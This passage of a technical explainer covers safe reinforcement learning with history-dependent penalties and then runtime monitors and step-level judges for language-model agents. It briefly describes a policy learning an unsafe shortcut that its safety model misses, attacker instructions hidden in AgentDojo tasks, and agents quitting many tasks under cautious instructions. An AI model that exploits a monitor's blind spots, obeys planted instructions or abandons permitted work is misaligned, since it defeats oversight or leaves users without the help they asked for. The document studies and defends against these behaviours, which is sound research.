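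The pathwise estimate also has a weakness, which is that it vanishes when the safety model predicts a probability very close to 0 or 1. The predicted probability $p$ usually comes from an S-shaped curve with slope $p(1-p)$. This slope is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.0001 at $p = 0.9999$, so a run that is almost certainly unsafe gives the policy almost no direction for improvement. Low and colleagues recommend regularising the safety model to keep its predictions away from these extremes, for example with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. They also start $\lambda$ at 1 rather than 0, so that the policy doesn't quickly settle where every run is plainly unsafe.

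A safety model can classify nearly every run correctly and still have derivatives that move the policy in a poor direction, because training compares only the model's outputs with the labels.

### Grid worlds, a dirty zone and a server room

Low and colleagues tested the two estimates on the box-pushing and driving grids of Saisubramanian and colleagues, and included that group's lexicographic planner for comparison. The table gives averages over five problems per task. The penalty is 5 for each mild side effect and 10 for each severe one.

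| Method | Box-pushing: reward | Box-pushing: penalty | Driving: reward | Driving: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic planner | −30.4 | 0.8 | −26.6 | 8.2 |
| Score-function estimate | −28.3 | 59.0 | −28.1 | 5.1 |
| Pathwise estimate | −26.8 | 0.3 | −25.8 | 3.0 |

The pathwise estimate had the best result in every column. Its advantage over the score-function estimate was very large in box-pushing, where side effects occur only while the robot is pushing the box. The score-function estimate adjusts every action in a bad run, including those before the robot picks up the box. The differences in driving are less certain because the penalties varied widely, with standard deviations between 6.6 and 8.8.

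The side effects in the table depend on a single state and action, and Low and colleagues replaced their recurrent safety model with one that takes a single step as input. The experiment therefore compares ways of training a policy with a per-step hazard and does not test hazards that depend on history. They report that the pathwise estimate also did better with history-dependent side effects on these grids, but the main paper gives no figures.

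Two further tasks do have history-dependent side effects. In a navigation task, a robot heads for a goal on the far side of a dirty zone. Over a whole run, one step in the zone is harmless, two or three are a mild side effect, and four or more are a severe one. In a heating task, the agent controls the warm air for several connected rooms, including a server room that may not be above 21 °C for more than one step in a row. The ordinary reward favours about 21.75 °C in every room, so an agent that ignores the rule will break it.

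In both tasks, the researchers required 95 per cent of runs to be free of side effects. The safety models were trained on close to 200,000 labelled runs and were about 99 per cent accurate. In navigation, the pathwise method almost always met the target, while the score-function method never did and also earned less reward. In heating, the pathwise method reached a safe policy in most of the five training repetitions, while the score-function method never converged.

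The results are strong evidence that the pathwise estimate is better when the designer has a differentiable model of the environment, but weaker evidence that the penalty had to depend on the whole run. The only other method in the plots was an ordinary agent that had no information about the hazard and caused side effects in nearly every run. In the navigation run that Low and colleagues describe in detail, the robot began to cross the dirty zone after about 150 rounds of training. The multiplier then rose, and by about round 500 the robot had found a path around the zone. A per-step penalty for being in the zone could have produced the same detour, and a penalty for every step above 21 °C might have kept the server room cool enough. A test with such a penalty would show how much more reward, if any, the agent gets with the run-level penalty.

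### Learning from safety scores at each step

The pathwise estimate is not available when the designer can run the environment but has no formula for it. For this case, Low and Kumar developed SafeSAC-H, which extends soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control. Their safety model gives each step a score, $\log p_t$, that depends on the summary $h_t$ of earlier steps, so training can treat the scores as per-step rewards.

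Low and Kumar arrive at this by treating control as a problem of inference. They imagine two events at each step: the agent acts well, with a probability proportional to $\exp(r_t)$, and the step is safe, with probability $p_t$. They then look for the policy whose runs are as close as possible to the runs in which both events happen at every step. If closeness means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, this policy maximises

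$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(r(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\log p_t - \alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t,h_t)\big)\Big].$$

The derivation weights all three terms equally. Low and Kumar add $\lambda$ because rewards and safety scores can have very different scales, and $\alpha$ to control how much the agent experiments.

The algorithm learns two *critics*, which are networks that predict future totals. One predicts reward, and the other predicts the sum of safety scores from the present step to the end of the run:

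$$Q_\psi(s_t,h_t,a_t) = \log p_t + \mathbb{E}\big[Q_\psi(s_{t+1},h_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big].$$

Each action is now credited only with the scores at its own step and afterwards, which removes much of the noise in the score-function estimate. The published pseudocode trains the safety critic on $p_t$ instead of $\log p_t$, which matters for severe violations. When $p_t$ falls from 0.05 to 0.0001, the logarithmic penalty rises from 3 to 9, but $1-p_t$ barely changes.

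SafeSAC-H can also learn from old experience. The safety model adds $h_t$ and $p_t$ to each stored step, including steps from the unconstrained agent whose data trained the safety model. Starting with this experience, SafeSAC-H received more reward than ordinary SAC early in training on two walking and hopping tasks, although ordinary SAC received more in the end.

Low and Kumar tested the algorithm on nine tasks with history-dependent rules, such as a limit on average speed over the last 50 steps. They required 90 per cent of runs to obey the rule. They repeated the training ten times, and each time they regularly scored 100 test runs by the true rule. On the simulated walkers, balls and cars, SafeSAC-H learned safe policies that earned good rewards, while ordinary SAC quickly became unsafe.

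To test the value of memory, they removed $h$ from the policy and both critics. The agent did worse in three tasks (a two-legged walker, a hopper and a car that drives in circles) but still performed decently in almost all tasks. A model with access to $h$ still supplied the safety scores, so the safety critic learned, for each state and action, the average score over the histories that usually lead there. This can be enough when much of the past can be inferred from the current state. For example, a walker that is moving fast has probably been moving fast for a while, and slowing down whenever it is fast would keep its average speed low.

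The test supports the claim that a policy sometimes needs memory, even when its penalty already depends on history. To find out whether the penalty itself must depend on history, the researchers would have to train a third agent with a safety model that has no $h$, on the same labels.

### A limit that is stricter than it looks

The designer's requirement is that at least 90 per cent of runs are safe. If $X = \sum_t \log p_t$ is the score of a whole run, the predicted probability that it is safe is $\exp(X)$, and the requirement becomes $\mathbb{E}[\exp(X)] \ge 0.9$. This is not a limit on a sum, so Low and Kumar replace it with

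$$\exp\big(\mathbb{E}[X]\big) \ge 0.9, \qquad\text{which is the same as}\qquad \mathbb{E}[X] \ge \log 0.9 \approx -0.105.$$

By Jensen's inequality, $\mathbb{E}[\exp(X)]$ is never smaller than $\exp(\mathbb{E}[X])$, so under the safety model's predictions, a policy that meets the new limit also meets the old one. But the new limit can be much stricter. If safe runs score 0 and unsafe runs score −10, a share $q$ of unsafe runs gives an average of $-10q$. The new limit then allows $q$ to be at most $0.105/10$, or about 1 per cent, instead of the 10 per cent the designer asked for.

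| Score of an unsafe run | Unsafe runs allowed by $\mathbb{E}[\exp(X)] \ge 0.9$ | Unsafe runs allowed by $\exp(\mathbb{E}[X]) \ge 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 15.8% | 10.5% |
| −3 | 10.5% | 3.5% |
| −10 | 10.0% | 1.1% |
| −20 | 10.0% | 0.5% |

The limit thus depends on how confident the safety model is. If retraining lowers the model's scores for unsafe runs from −3 to −20, the policy has to become about seven times safer, even though the rule and the target haven't changed.

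Safe runs can also use up the allowance. A safe run with a predicted probability of 0.95 scores −0.051, which uses about half of the 0.105 available. If the model gives every step of a safe 1,000-step run a probability of 0.999, the run scores about −1. No policy could then meet the limit, and $\lambda$ would keep rising until the safety score outweighed almost everything else in the agent's objective.

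This hidden margin complicates another of Low and Kumar's comparisons. They trained a version of SafeSAC-H that adjusts $\lambda$ with the original limit, and it missed the 90 per cent target in every task. They conclude that the original limit sets $\lambda$ too low. But that limit stops raising $\lambda$ as soon as the *predicted* share of safe runs reaches 90 per cent, so even a small overestimate by the safety model leaves the true share below the target. The stricter limit has room for such errors, so a fairer comparison would give the original limit a target of 99 per cent.

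TraCeS uses the same replacement. Low and colleagues prove a bound on the difference it makes:

$$\log \mathbb{E}[\hat p] - \mathbb{E}[\log \hat p] \le \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)}{2\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\hat p$ is the predicted probability that a run is safe and $\varepsilon$ is the smallest value it can take. They acknowledge that the bound can be loose for long runs. It is already very loose in the example above. If a tenth of runs score −10 and the rest 0, the true difference is about 0.9, while the bound is about 22 million.

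The designer therefore can't infer the actual violation rate from the target. With 1,000 labelled runs in each of four tasks, agents trained with TraCeS kept their average cost within the limit of 25 for targets of 0.99 and 0.9. At 0.8, the hopping robot's average cost was slightly over the limit, at 26.7, and at 0.5 all four robots exceeded it. A practical approach is to measure the true violation rate after training, then raise the target if the policy commits too many violations or lower it if the policy is too cautious.

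### Scoring runs by the true rule

The safety model should not be used to evaluate a policy that was trained to satisfy it. Suppose one in 1,000 of the original training runs contained an unsafe shortcut that the model classifies as safe. This error lowers the model's accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. But if the shortcut earns extra reward, training may make it the policy's usual behaviour. The model would then misclassify most runs as safe and flag almost no violations.

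In a simulator, a program can apply the true rule to each test run, as Low and Kumar did. If only people can recognise the harm, they should label new runs without seeing the model's scores. They should also not know which method produced each run, a precaution Low and colleagues took in their test with human labels.

The designer should also report the quantity the limit applies to. TraCeS limits the share of unsafe runs, but its main results give average costs. In one task, a run was unsafe if its cost exceeded 25, and the average cost was 24.7. Either a few runs or a great many could have been unsafe with that average, so the share of runs above 25 would be more informative.

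### Labelling runs from the trained policy

A safety model learns from the runs of earlier policies, and may be less accurate on the final policy's runs. Low and Kumar trained their model once, before the safe agent started to learn. TraCeS keeps retraining its model, each time after at least 20 new labelled runs. Labelling takes most of the extra effort. The extra computation is small, and in two tasks training took about 4 per cent longer than with a standard Lagrangian method.

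TraCeS chooses the runs for which its model's predictions are least certain. These runs are useful for training but unsuitable for measuring safety, because they are not typical. To measure safety, the designer needs a random sample that is not used in training. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) uses this kind of sample to calibrate a method for learning from a fixed collection of runs. It draws runs uniformly at random, without picking any run twice, and obtains a safe-or-unsafe label for each, which allows an exact statistical test for the collection. For example, if a designer labels 100 of 1,000 stored runs and finds no unsafe ones, the collection contains at most 28 unsafe runs, with 95 per cent confidence. This result covers only the stored runs. A policy trained on them will produce different runs, so measuring its safety requires a new sample.

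### Testing pairs with exchanged endings

A random sample may contain few runs in which history makes a difference. The designer can add such runs by swapping the endings of two runs, as in the exchange test. In a simulator, the designer replays each run's history and then applies the other run's later actions, with the same random draws. The designer then labels the two original runs and the two swapped ones by the true rule and compares the safety model's scores with the labels.

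For the delivery robot, a model with a useful memory should rate hot-hot as almost certainly unsafe and the other three runs as almost certainly safe, which a model without memory can't do. If double hot passes are rare, a model could fail this test and still have high accuracy on a random sample.

The policy needs a similar test. The designer can place the robot at the junction after a hot pass and again after a cool one and compare its choices. If the robot makes the same choice both times, it hasn't learned to use its memory.

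On a physical machine, two runs rarely reach exactly the same state, so the designer has to splice them where their states closely match. The state must also include everything that affects what happens next, or the spliced run may be physically impossible.

### How many test runs are enough

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an expected cost is an average over infinitely many runs, which an experiment can only estimate from a finite number. The share of unsafe runs must be estimated in the same way. If the true share is $p$, the probability of seeing no violation in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. For 100 runs, this probability is 5 per cent when $p$ is about 0.03, so 100 runs without a violation are still compatible with a violation rate of nearly 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

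The same calculation shows how many violations a designer can accept in a test of 100 runs. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 10 per cent of runs are unsafe, the designer can accept at most four violations, or at most one if the limit is 5 per cent. A policy with five violations in 100 runs meets a target of 95 per cent safe runs in the sample, but its true violation rate could easily be 8 per cent. Ruling out a violation rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a violation.

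These figures apply to one fixed policy. Because the multiplier keeps changing during training, a policy can be safe after one round and unsafe after the next, so the designer should freeze the policy before the test. Anyone who compares many saved policies and keeps the one with the fewest violations also needs fresh runs for the final test, since that policy's low count may be due to chance.

Repeating the training instead measures how reliably the method produces safe policies. Ten repetitions with 100 test runs each are not equivalent to 1,000 tests of the policy that the designer will use. Even if all ten policies are safe, up to 26 per cent of future training attempts could produce an unsafe one, at the same level of confidence.

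## Language-model agents, whose state is the transcript

A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by opening files, running code or sending emails. Software records the user's instructions, every tool call and every result in a transcript, which the model reads before choosing its next action. The agent's state is therefore its whole history, which is the extreme case where every hazard becomes Markovian.

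Let $C$ be any penalty that a judge can calculate from a finished transcript. The designer can charge nothing while the agent works and the full amount when it stops:

$$c(s_t,a_t) = \begin{cases} C(s_t,a_t) & \text{if } a_t \text{ ends the run},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

These per-step penalties add up to $C$ for every run. As in a tree-shaped environment, no two histories lead to the same state, so there is nothing to swap in the exchange test.

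Having the transcript as the state doesn't help the designer much in practice. If an agent makes 300 tool calls and the penalty arrives after the last one, the penalty doesn't show which call did the damage. The designer still has to work out what the judge should read, how to assign blame to individual actions, and what the transcript leaves out.

### Reading credentials and sending an email

Suppose an agent reads a file that contains either passwords or public information. It then either emails the contents to someone outside the company or saves a copy on its own disk.

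| First action | Second action | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| read passwords | send email | 1 |
| read passwords | save copy | 0 |
| read public file | send email | 0 |
| read public file | save copy | 0 |

Reading the passwords and sending an email are each harmless alone. The first and last runs have a combined harm of 1, but swapping their second actions gives two runs with a combined harm of 0, even though the actions are the same in total. A judge that is shown only one type of tool call at a time therefore cannot assign penalties that add up to the harm in every run.

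With one bit of memory, the hazard can be penalized per step. The bit starts at 0 and changes to 1 when the agent opens the password file. The penalty is 1 if the agent sends an email while the bit is 1, and 0 otherwise.

If the agent can choose what to write, a penalty based on this bit is too cautious, because it would also apply to an email about lunch. The designer could let the judge read the email instead. If the email includes the words "admin password", the judge can recognize the leak from that action alone. But if it includes an eight-digit number, the judge may need to know that the number came from the password file. One judge can therefore detect a leak from a single step, while another needs the history to detect the same leak.

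A more detailed memory could record where each piece of information came from. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) do something similar when they generate artificial runs to train a judge, tagging each tool-call argument as coming from the user, an earlier tool result or the system.

### What the transcript leaves out

The transcript may not go back far enough. Suppose an agent copies an access code from the password file into its notes on Monday, then emails the notes in a new session on Tuesday. Tuesday's transcript does not show the agent opening the password file, so if the bit starts at 0 in each session, the leak would go undetected. The designer could attach the bit to the notes, so that opening them in a later session sets that session's bit to 1.

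Long sessions can have the same problem, because a model can read only a limited amount of text and software often removes or summarises the oldest part of a transcript. A summary might keep "checked the configuration files" but omit that one of them contained passwords. If the judge reads the complete log and the agent reads the summary, the penalty may be correct but depend on something the agent can't see, as it did when only the delivery robot's supervisor counted hot passes. Storing the bit outside the transcript and showing it to both the judge and the agent would solve this.

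Outside systems can also change without leaving a trace in the transcript. For example, an agent might save a report in a private folder that a colleague later makes public. To find this leak, a judge would have to inspect the folder's permissions as well as the transcript. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) accordingly models the agent's task as a partially observable Markov decision process, where the agent receives observations instead of the full state.

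### Where training places the cost

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, train a language model on a safety cost for whole responses. Their method, CS-RLHF, is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A cost model reads a prompt $x$ and a finished response $y$ and outputs $c(x,y)$, a score between 0 (safe) and 1 (unsafe). They trained it on 2,500 responses with safe or unsafe labels. The language model then learns to maximise

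$$J_R - \lambda \max(J_C, 0), \qquad J_C = \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - d,$$

where $J_R$ is the expected reward for helpfulness and $d$ is the limit. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$ stays fixed during training, and the penalty applies only when the expected cost is over the limit.

The delivery robot shows why this can be more stable. When the robot could not remember its first pass, no multiplier made the best policy within the limit, a hot pass with probability $q = 0.1$, its only best choice. With the new penalty, the objective is

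$$1 + 2q - \lambda \max(q/2 - 0.05,\, 0).$$

For any fixed $\lambda$ above 4, this rises until $q = 0.1$ and then falls, so the designer doesn't have to find an exact value of $\lambda$.

Pandit and colleagues also bound how far the best policy for this objective can exceed the limit. Its penalty can't be larger than the reward it gains over the best policy within the limit, or the policy within the limit would score higher. If expected rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\lambda$ is 20, the weight they used, the excess is at most $1/20 = 0.05$. The bound applies to the average cost over all prompts, not the cost of each response, and training may not find the best policy.

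In a comparison on 1,172 prompts, people judged the responses from Pandit and colleagues' model less harmful than those from Safe RLHF, an earlier method with an adjustable multiplier. Their model's win rate was 59 per cent, counting ties as half. The two methods also use different cost models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fixed weight.

A language model writes its response one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The cost model scores the response as a whole, so in a token-by-token account its cost arrives with the final token. Pandit and colleagues train the model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that usually relies on a critic to spread such a cost backwards. The critic estimates $V(s)$, the expected final cost given everything written so far. The blame for each action is the change it causes in this estimate:

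$$\delta_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where the actual cost replaces $V$ at the end of the run.

The same calculation works if we treat each tool call as one action. Suppose the agent reads the passwords in half its runs and then sends an email in 60 per cent of those runs. The expected leak is 0.3 at the start, 0.6 after the agent reads the passwords, and 1 after it sends the email. Reading the passwords gets a blame of 0.3, and sending the email gets 0.4. If the agent always sent an email after reading the passwords, the expected leak would be 1 once it had read them, and the email would get no blame. The blame for an action depends on what the agent usually does next.

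This works well only if the critic recognises that reading the passwords increased the risk. An untrained critic may give the same estimate throughout the run, so that all the blame falls on the last action. PPO usually allows for this by adding later changes to an action's blame, with weights that shrink by a factor $\kappa$ per step:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \kappa\,\delta_{t+1} + \kappa^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

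With $\kappa = 0.95$, a common choice, an action 20 steps before the end receives 36 per cent of the final change, one 100 steps before the end receives 0.6 per cent, and one 200 steps before the end receives less than 0.004 per cent. If each token counts as a step, a few tool calls can take up that many steps.

Setting $\kappa$ to 1 stops the blame from fading, but every action in the run then gets the same blame if the critic's estimate is constant. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic, also gives all the tokens in a response the same credit, based on how the response compares with other responses to the same prompt. Both methods have the same noise problem as the score-function estimate.

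CS-RLHF was designed for conversations, not for agents that use tools, so its results do not show whether an agent can learn from a penalty at the end which of several hundred tool calls to avoid. For a known hazard such as the password leak, the designer can penalize the agent when it sends the email instead of waiting until the end.

### Runs whose steps each look safe

Several studies from 2026 test how well a judge can recognise unsafe runs. They do not train the agent on the judge's scores, so they are not evidence about how the agent would behave if it were penalised using those scores.

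*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) uses a runtime monitor with hand-built memory as the judge. The monitor records the most sensitive data the agent has read so far (five possible values), the most powerful type of tool it has used (four), and whether its latest action can be undone (three), so the memory has 60 states. Twelve rules assign each state a risk level from "safe" to "violated". For example, reading credentials is "elevated", and an irreversible network action after reading them is "violated".

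A Claude Sonnet agent attempted 40 simulated office and programming tasks, in 357 runs averaging 8.3 steps. The rates at which it moved between risk levels were estimated from 285 of these runs and used to predict violations within the next few steps. In communication tasks, an agent at the "mild" level had an 85 per cent chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging tasks, the chance was below 5 per cent from any level.

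The next table compares this monitor with three others on the remaining 72 runs.

| Monitor | Violating runs caught | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Language model that sees one step | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Language model that also sees the last three actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Risk levels and task category | 94.7% | 11.8% |

The difference is large, but it may not come from remembering the agent's steps. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in violations, as did 6 of the other 157 runs. A monitor that flagged every communication and data-handling run, without reading any steps, would catch 97 per cent of the violations in the full dataset and flag 12 per cent of the safe runs. The best monitor achieved almost exactly the same rates. It gave an average of 3.7 steps of warning, but flagging runs by category would give more.

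The labels also favour the monitor, because the labels and the monitor are based on the same 60 states. Neither depends on what an email contains, so a run can count as a leak even if the agent removed all the private details before sending a summary. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate.

The memory also doesn't record the order of events. Suppose an agent sends a harmless email, then reads credentials and then permanently deletes a local file. The memory then contains credential access, network access and an irreversible action, so the rules classify the run as "violated" although no data left the company. The single bit in the password example avoids this mistake because the penalty applies only to an email sent after the agent has read the passwords.

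### Immediate and accumulated risk

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead learns the memory with a recurrent network like the one in Low and Kumar's safety model. Before each action, the network predicts the state that would follow and gives two scores. One estimates whether the action itself would cause harm, and the other the risk that has built up over the run.

To train the second score, they give a target value to each step in a fixed window before the first harmful action. If that action comes at step $t^*$, the target for an earlier step $t$ is

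$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{t^* - t - 1}{\rho}\right),$$

where $\rho$ controls how quickly the target falls with distance. With $\rho = 2$, for example, the targets are 1, 0.61 and 0.37 for the three steps before the harm. These targets depend only on timing, so a spelling check just before a leak gets a higher value than reading the passwords two steps earlier. Safe runs should correct some of this, because they contain spelling checks too.

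DreamGuard was trained on some runs from the SafetyDrift dataset and tested on a held-out set of others. It caught 96.3 per cent of the unsafe runs, each time intervening before the first harmful step, and flagged 3.7 per cent of the safe ones. That false-alarm rate is well below the 12 per cent that task categories alone would give on the full dataset, which suggests that the steps provide useful information. But Lin and colleagues used their own step labels and data split, so the comparison is only rough.

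They also removed parts of the system one at a time and tested each version on ASSE-Security, a benchmark that covers data leaks and unauthorised access.

| Version | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged | Unsafe runs stopped before the first harmful step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 77.2% | 9.8% | 34.8% |
| No immediate-harm score | 37.5% | 7.1% | 13.0% |
| No accumulated-risk score | 83.4% | 24.9% | 25.8% |
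| No recurrent memory | 100.0% | 73.7% | 61.7% |

The immediate-harm score was essential for catching unsafe runs. The accumulated-risk score mostly reduced false alarms and allowed earlier intervention, but removing it led to more unsafe runs being caught. Lin and colleagues classify the benchmark's hazards as mainly immediate, so the accumulated-risk score might be more useful for hazards that develop slowly.

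### Judging an action before it runs

The strongest argument for judging single steps is that a judge can block an action before it causes harm. An agent can't unsend an email, so even a perfect verdict on the finished run would come too late. A judge can still use the whole history when it evaluates a single step. StepGuard, the judge that Zheng and colleagues trained, takes the user's request, the transcript so far and the proposed tool call as input, and judges whether the call is safe.

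To train it, Zheng and colleagues generated groups of artificial runs. Each group has one unsafe run and two safe ones that share its history up to the risky step. In one safe run the agent refuses to take that step, and in the other it finds a safe alternative. Different actions after the same history therefore get different labels. Handling the password example requires learning instead that the same email can be safe after one history and unsafe after another. A fourth run in each group comes closer to this by using the same tools in a harmless situation. Adding such runs raised the F1 score, which penalizes both missed violations and false alarms, from 69.2 to 75.2 on one of the step-level benchmarks.

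The next table gives average accuracy on three benchmarks of whole runs and two of single steps.

| Judge | Whole runs | Single steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, a general language model | 70.5% | 79.3% |
| AgentDoG, built on Qwen3-4B | 74.1% | 52.5% |
| TS-Guard, trained to judge tool calls | 71.5% | 84.0% |
| StepGuard, built on Qwen3-4B | 83.0% | 84.8% |

The two columns use different tests, so scores are best compared within each column. AgentDoG was better than the model it was built on at judging whole runs but much worse at judging individual steps. A designer who wants to stop harm in progress therefore can't assume that a model that judges finished runs well will also judge steps well.

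Labels on partial runs can also improve judgements of whole runs. With the same number of training examples, adding such labels raised StepGuard's accuracy on the whole-run benchmarks from 80.4 to 83.8 per cent. The gain was modest, but it supports the use of checkpoints, which also helped with the robots in TraCeS.

Zheng and colleagues then used StepGuard to check a working agent's actions in AgentDojo, a set of everyday tasks in which some of the text the agent reads contains an attacker's instructions. StepGuard reduced the attack success rate from 25.1 per cent with no judge to 1.2 per cent, and the agent completed slightly more of its legitimate tasks. On AgentHarm, a benchmark that includes harmful requests from users, StepGuard also reduced harmful behaviour, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 70.9 to 52.8 per cent.

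Each check took about 0.6 seconds, or 7 per cent of the total time on AgentDojo, where a task needed about four checks. At the same speed, 300 checks would take three minutes. False alarms are a bigger problem for long runs. If a judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of safe actions, each independently, it will flag at least one action in 63 per cent of safe runs with 100 actions. Lin and colleagues address this by setting their thresholds from the highest score in each safe run, which controls the share of safe runs with any false alarm.

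The agent can also stop itself. Bonagiri and colleagues instructed agents to quit when they could not rule out harm or needed more information, and tested 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks. Another language model scored each complete run for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. With the instructions, safety rose by an average of 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The effect varied widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72 per cent of its tasks and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22, while Llama 3.1 8B never quit and became slightly less safe. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that the agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly, which would explain why helpfulness barely changed.

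### Duties left undone

An agent can cause harm by omitting a necessary step. For example, it might decrypt a customer database to repair it, as the task requires, and then finish without deleting the decrypted copy. Each action in the transcript may be acceptable, so a judge that checks only for forbidden actions would find nothing to block.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, call such a missing safety action an unfulfilled obligation. They studied programming agents on SusVibes, a benchmark that tests separately whether code works and whether it is secure. Of the runs in which the model GLM-5.3 produced working code, 81 per cent failed the security tests. A language model examined these failures and found unfulfilled obligations in 57 per cent of the working runs and forbidden actions in 30 per cent; some runs had both.

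Whether a failure counts as a missing action or a wrong one depends partly on how it is described. In one run, an agent added a "remember me" option to a login page but did not make the server reject expired sessions. Feng and colleagues count this as a missing action, but another labeller could call it writing insecure code. The decrypted copy is a clearer case, because the agent had to create it and its only mistake was not deleting it afterward.

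To test whether judges can find these omissions, they collected 240 real agent runs, half of them with at least one unfulfilled obligation. Two software engineers checked the labels. The best of 14 existing models found 49 per cent of the obligations, and none produced a complete and correct list for more than 10 per cent of the runs that had any. Across five models, the average share found fell from 43 per cent when at most four actions followed the earliest obligation to 25 per cent when more than 16 did. A judge that has the transcript may therefore still overlook what matters in it.

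A model trained on 40,000 artificial runs did better, finding 58 per cent of the obligations. Feng and colleagues tested it on a programming agent with 186 SusVibes tasks. When the agent first tried to finish, the model listed what still had to be done, and the agent could continue working. This raised the share of tasks with working and secure code from 6.5 to 15.1 per cent, while only reminding the agent to recheck its work raised it to 8.1 per cent. This is better evidence than the score on labelled runs because security tests measured the result. However, the agent was not retrained, and 22 of the 50 working solutions it produced with this guidance were still insecure.

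A per-step penalty also fits naturally at the point where the agent tries to finish. The memory would be a list of outstanding duties. Creating the decrypted copy would add "delete the copy" to the list, deleting it would remove the entry, and finishing would incur a penalty for each remaining entry. A judge that updated the list after every action would not have to search a long transcript for old duties, but it would still have to recognise each duty when it arose. The agent would also need a deadline, as with any penalty for an unfinished duty.
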